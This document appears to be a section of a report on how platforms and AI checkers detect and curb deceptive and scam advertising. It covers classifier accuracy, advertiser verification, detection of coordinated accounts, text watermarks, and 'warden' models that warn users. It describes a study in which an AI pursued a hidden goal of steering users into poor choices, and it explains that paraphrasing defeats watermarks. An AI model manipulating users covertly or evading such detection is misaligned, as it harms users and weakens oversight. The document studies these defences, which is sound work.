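Models detect clear cases of manipulation and deception well. Akbulut and colleagues tested one on examples that outside experts had labelled for eight manipulative techniques. It caught 93.8% of the manipulative examples, and 92.8% of the examples it flagged were manipulative. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a model caught 88.9% of the answers that most human annotators considered deceptive and wrongly flagged 11.4% of the others. The comparison excluded answers the annotators found unclear.

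People and models agree less when they rate how manipulative a conversation is. In *CogManip* (2026), people and a model both scored 1,680 dialogues, and the correlation between their scores was 0.459, so the model's scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in people's. *CogManip* calls this strong evidence of consistency and cites a very small p-value, but that value shows only that the correlation is not zero. People also scored very differently from one another, so the model was not the only source of disagreement.

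Amazon's checker agreed with human reviewers on 89.57% of 150,000 advertisements, but a program that approved every advertisement would have agreed with them on 97.21%. The checker passed more than half of the advertisements that people had rejected and rejected about 9% of those they had accepted. A stricter setting caught about 65% of the advertisements people had rejected but also stopped more than a third of those they had accepted. The team's own recheck suggests that some of the disagreements may have been the reviewers' mistakes.

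A checker can also miss the same errors as the model that wrote the text. If two reviewers each miss 20% of misleading texts, only 4% get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but 20% do when they miss the same texts. A model that writes that a vitamin prevents colds, because the claim was common in its training data, may well accept the claim when it acts as a checker. In the courtroom experiment described earlier, models with more training in persuasion more often accepted their own fabrications as true.

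Using a model from another developer may help, but developers train their models on much of the same text. *Confidently Deceptive* compared several models as judges, and the two strongest outside models had a kappa of 0.80 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The paper warns that agreement between judges does not show that they are accurate, because nobody had established which answers were truly deceptive. However, models make some different mistakes. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (2025), a Gemini model was better at finding hidden advertising, while a GPT model was more often right when it flagged a post.

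Giving the checker better evidence probably helps more. In the video study, the script checker was right in 94% of ratings when it could read the text printed in the product's photographs, and in 50% when it could not. The raters had seen its verdicts, which may have influenced them. A language model also rewrote faulty lines, such as replacing "a full year of battery life" with the "up to 12 months" in the seller's listing. The checker then passed 129 of the 134 scripts it had flagged, and people found a remaining fault in only seven of those. This is encouraging for claims that a checker can compare with a listing, but it does not cover faults that the checker initially missed.

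Companies can also show a model's findings to human reviewers. Agarwaal and colleagues found that reviewers who saw the findings marked the product as wrongly shown in 58% of scenes, while two reviewers who did not see them marked 26% on average. One reviewer checked the same advertisements with and without the findings. The share of scenes marked fell from 25% at the start to 12% at the end without the findings, but stayed between 50% and 61% with them.

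The model's findings evidently kept this reviewer marking faults, but some of the extra marks may have been wrong. In a separate test, only 46% of the model's flags were correct, yet reviewers accepted 75% of its findings. Part of that gap could reflect a worse batch of videos. With the model's findings, the typical review took 4.1 minutes instead of 2.9, which raised the cost per review from about $1.00 to $1.40.

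### Verification of advertisers' identity

Reviewers who read a plausible investment advertisement cannot tell whether the company behind it exists. If they reject it, the fraudster can open another account with a new email address. Identity verification makes opening another account harder because the platform asks for official documents before it accepts any advertising.

The most striking figures come from Taiwan, where verification became mandatory. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *United Against Fraud* (2026), government scans detected 77,484 investment scams in the worst week of 2024 and an average of about 388 a week in June 2026. Advertisements impersonating someone fell from 38,139 to about 670. Comparing a peak with an ordinary month exaggerates any decline, but that could hardly explain a 200-fold drop in investment scams.

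The improvement cannot all be attributed to verification, because in September 2026 the Ministry of Digital Affairs also described blacklists of related accounts and regular exchanges of intelligence with the platforms. The fall of up to 29% in Meta's own tests is a better guide to the effect of verification alone.

According to a Reuters report on Meta's internal documents (Carrier Management, 2025), unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. Fraudsters can still target countries with less strict rules. According to the Taipei Times (2025), Meta's system would not let the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz aim his test scam ads at Taiwan or Singapore, but he could choose the United States, Britain, the EU, India and Brazil.

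Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, or almost $8 billion a year based on 2024 revenue, though some of this money comes from fraud. The company has chosen to verify only some advertisers. Meta (2026) announced that it wanted verified advertisers to provide 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%, with the rest coming from low-risk businesses such as a local ice cream shop.

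Measuring verification by share of revenue can overstate how many advertisers are covered, because a few large customers may account for much of the money. In November 2026 a Meta official said that half of the company's advertisers were verified, according to Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026), although she may have meant only those in Türkiye. A fraudster who spends little could be in the unverified half.

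Verified advertisers can also lie. Google's *Expanding financial advertiser verification across Europe* reports that its identity checks cover more than 98% of the advertisements people see in the EU, yet Google still blocked or removed over 1.6 billion advertisements there in a year. Google now checks financial advertisers against official registers too. These registers can show that a firm has permission to sell investments, but not that its advertisement describes them honestly.

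### Detecting coordinated accounts by behaviour

A platform can identify accounts run by the same person by comparing what the accounts do, such as which links they share. Moderators who read posts one at a time cannot do this.

Suppose 10,000 accounts on a platform each share ten links in a week, chosen at random from the same 1,000. The chance that two particular accounts have at least five links in common is about one in 130 million. With about 50 million pairs of accounts, the platform should expect fewer than one such pair on average. If it finds 30 accounts that all overlap this much with one another, chance is not a reasonable explanation, even if their posts sound different.

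Real people do not choose links at random, and supporters of the same party or football club may share the same ten articles on the same morning. A platform that banned them all would silence a genuine movement. Investigators therefore also need evidence such as shared devices and payments, which usually only the platform has. If AI agents behaved differently on each account, the accounts would be harder to connect to one another.

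Removing accounts can achieve far more than removing single texts. Meta told Taiwan's government that it had removed 10.9 million scam advertisements there since March 2024 and disabled more than 40,000 accounts that placed such advertisements. If the two figures cover the same period, that is about 270 advertisements per account. However, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) states that Meta failed to introduce or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that post scam advertisements in bulk. The Oman Observer's *Meta ordered to protect users From AI scams on Instagram, Facebook* (2026) reports that Meta rejects the findings and says it removed 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams in a year.

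### Watermarks and provenance marks

People often cannot recognise short machine-written texts, so a developer can build a hidden statistical mark into the model's choice of words. In a well-known method from 2023, software uses the preceding word and a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words before each choice, and makes the green ones slightly more likely. If the two groups are equal in size, about half of the words in an ordinary text will be green. A detector with the key counts them and calculates

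z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

Here *T* is the number of tokens and *G* is the number of green tokens. The score is the number of standard deviations by which *G* exceeds the count expected by chance. About one ordinary text in 30,000 would score above 4 by chance. The examples below assume that the model chooses green tokens 70% of the time and that heavy editing destroys the pattern in half of the text.

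| Text | Tokens | Green tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited post | 200 | 140 | 5.7 |
| Heavily edited post | 200 | 120 | 2.8 |
| Heavily edited article | 800 | 480 | 5.7 |
| Unedited short advertisement | 30 | 21 | 2.2 |

A watermark can survive editing in a long article but may be undetectable in a short advertisement, even an unedited one. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer and colleagues needed about 800 tokens on average to detect a watermark after people had thoroughly paraphrased the text. An operator can also rewrite all the text with a model that doesn't add a watermark.

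Provenance marks are signed records, attached to a file, of who made it and with what software. They are more fragile in text because anyone who copies the words into a new post leaves the record behind.

A watermark could help authorities find publishers who ignore the EU's labelling duty. But neither a watermark nor a label shows whether a text is true, and a missing mark does not indicate that a human wrote the text.

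### Removal, archives and outside audits

Monitoring after publication can catch what reviewers missed, and moderators can use reports from the public to decide where to look. Taiwan's reporting website received 1,105,170 reports between September 2024 and July 2026, and officials confirmed 542,082 of them as fraud. Moderators who check such reports find a problem in about one of every two, whereas in the earlier example of a million texts, 3% of which were misleading, they would have to read about 33 texts to find a misleading one.

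People may lose money before a platform removes a fraudulent advertisement, so speed matters. Under rules that Taiwan's government proposed in 2024, a platform that left such an advertisement up for more than 24 hours after an official notice could be fined up to NT$25 million, or about $780,000, according to the Taipei Times (2024). The Reuters investigation collected by The Pulitzer Prizes describes a case in which someone took over a Canadian air force recruiter's Facebook account to promote a cryptocurrency scam. The recruiter estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports. Meta took the account offline after more than a month, and by then the scammer had defrauded at least four of her military colleagues.

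Fast removal also requires rules that prohibit the deception. When Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples of scams, the company's staff concluded that only 23% broke its policies. The others, including promotions for fake concert tickets, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter".

A public advertising archive lets outsiders compare messages that different audiences saw separately. A journalist could use one to find contradictory promises, like those made to homeowners and tenants in the earlier example. But archives usually contain only paid advertising, and they are useful only if they keep advertisements that were later blocked. Meta changed its Ad Library so that searches show only active advertisements by default, which hides the fraudulent ones it has already blocked.

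Outside audits can be cheap, like the two-person audit in Cyprus, but they depend on access to the platform's data. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data, and that Meta lacked a simple way for users to report illegal content (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

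### Warnings and advisory models

Nobody can review a sales chatbot's reply before the customer sees it, so the remaining option is to help the customer during the conversation. Disclosure alone may not be enough, since more than half of the people in the book experiment chose a sponsored book despite the label.

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested a more active form of help with 120 people. Each participant discussed four decisions with an AI: which of two candidates to hire, which files a coding assistant could access, which strategy to present to a company's board and which of three funds to invest in. In two conversations, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as steering the person towards a poor fund with a high broker's fee. In the other two it helped honestly.

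Some participants also had a "warden", a second, weaker model that read the conversation. After each of the AI's messages, the warden could send the participant private advice if it detected manipulation. It could not block or change anything, and it had no access to the AI's hidden reasoning.

People made the decision the manipulative AI steered them toward 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The reduction was largest for the investment decision (45 percentage points) and smallest for the hiring decision (19 points, which could be due to chance). These rates include people who would have made the same choice anyway. The experiment produced only about 240 manipulative conversations, so the results for single decisions are uncertain.

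The warden also did some damage, lowering the honest AI's success rate by 8.6 points. In the hiring task, it too often mistook an ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths for an attempt to steer the user. Suppose that losing a good decision to a false warning is as costly as giving in to manipulation. If *q* is the share of conversations that are manipulative, the warden does more good than harm when

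35.0q > 8.6(1 − q)

This is true if *q* is above about 20%. Half of the conversations in the experiment were manipulative, but the share in ordinary use is probably much lower. If giving in to manipulation is ten times as bad as a false warning, the threshold falls to about 2.4%. A warden therefore makes more sense when users are choosing investments than when they are choosing novels.

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which a model played the user. Wardens cut the manipulative AI's success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%, and even a warden no more capable than the simulated user cut it to 13.5%. A simple instruction to be sceptical also worked fairly well, though several wardens did better. No single simulated user accurately predicted how people behaved, so the experiment with people is better evidence.

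A warden has to read private conversations, which creates a privacy risk unless the warden runs on the user's device. It should come from someone other than the seller, who would gain from suppressing its warnings.

### Operators who run their own models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. A propagandist who does this can choose a model that was not trained to refuse requests or to be faithful to its sources, leave out any watermark, and hide the prompts from AI companies. Controls on platforms and users' devices can still work, since the text has to reach an audience.

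| Control | Can it reach an operator with its own model? |
|---|---|
| Refusals, watermarks and account bans by an AI company | No |
| Review by risk and model reviewers | Only if the platform or publisher carries them out |
| Identity verification | Yes, if the operator buys advertising |
| Detection of coordinated accounts | Yes, if the operator uses a platform's accounts |
| Removal and outside audits | Yes, but only after publication |
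| Advertising archives | Usually only for paid advertising |
| Warnings and wardens | Yes, if the user has the software |

An operator who also owns the website can avoid platforms' controls until someone shares the text on a platform. DC Weekly's story about Zelensky's yachts, for example, spread through social media, which gave platforms a chance to limit it. If a dishonest shop runs a chatbot on its own site, platforms have no such chance once a customer has arrived, and the customer's only immediate protection is their own scepticism or a warden.
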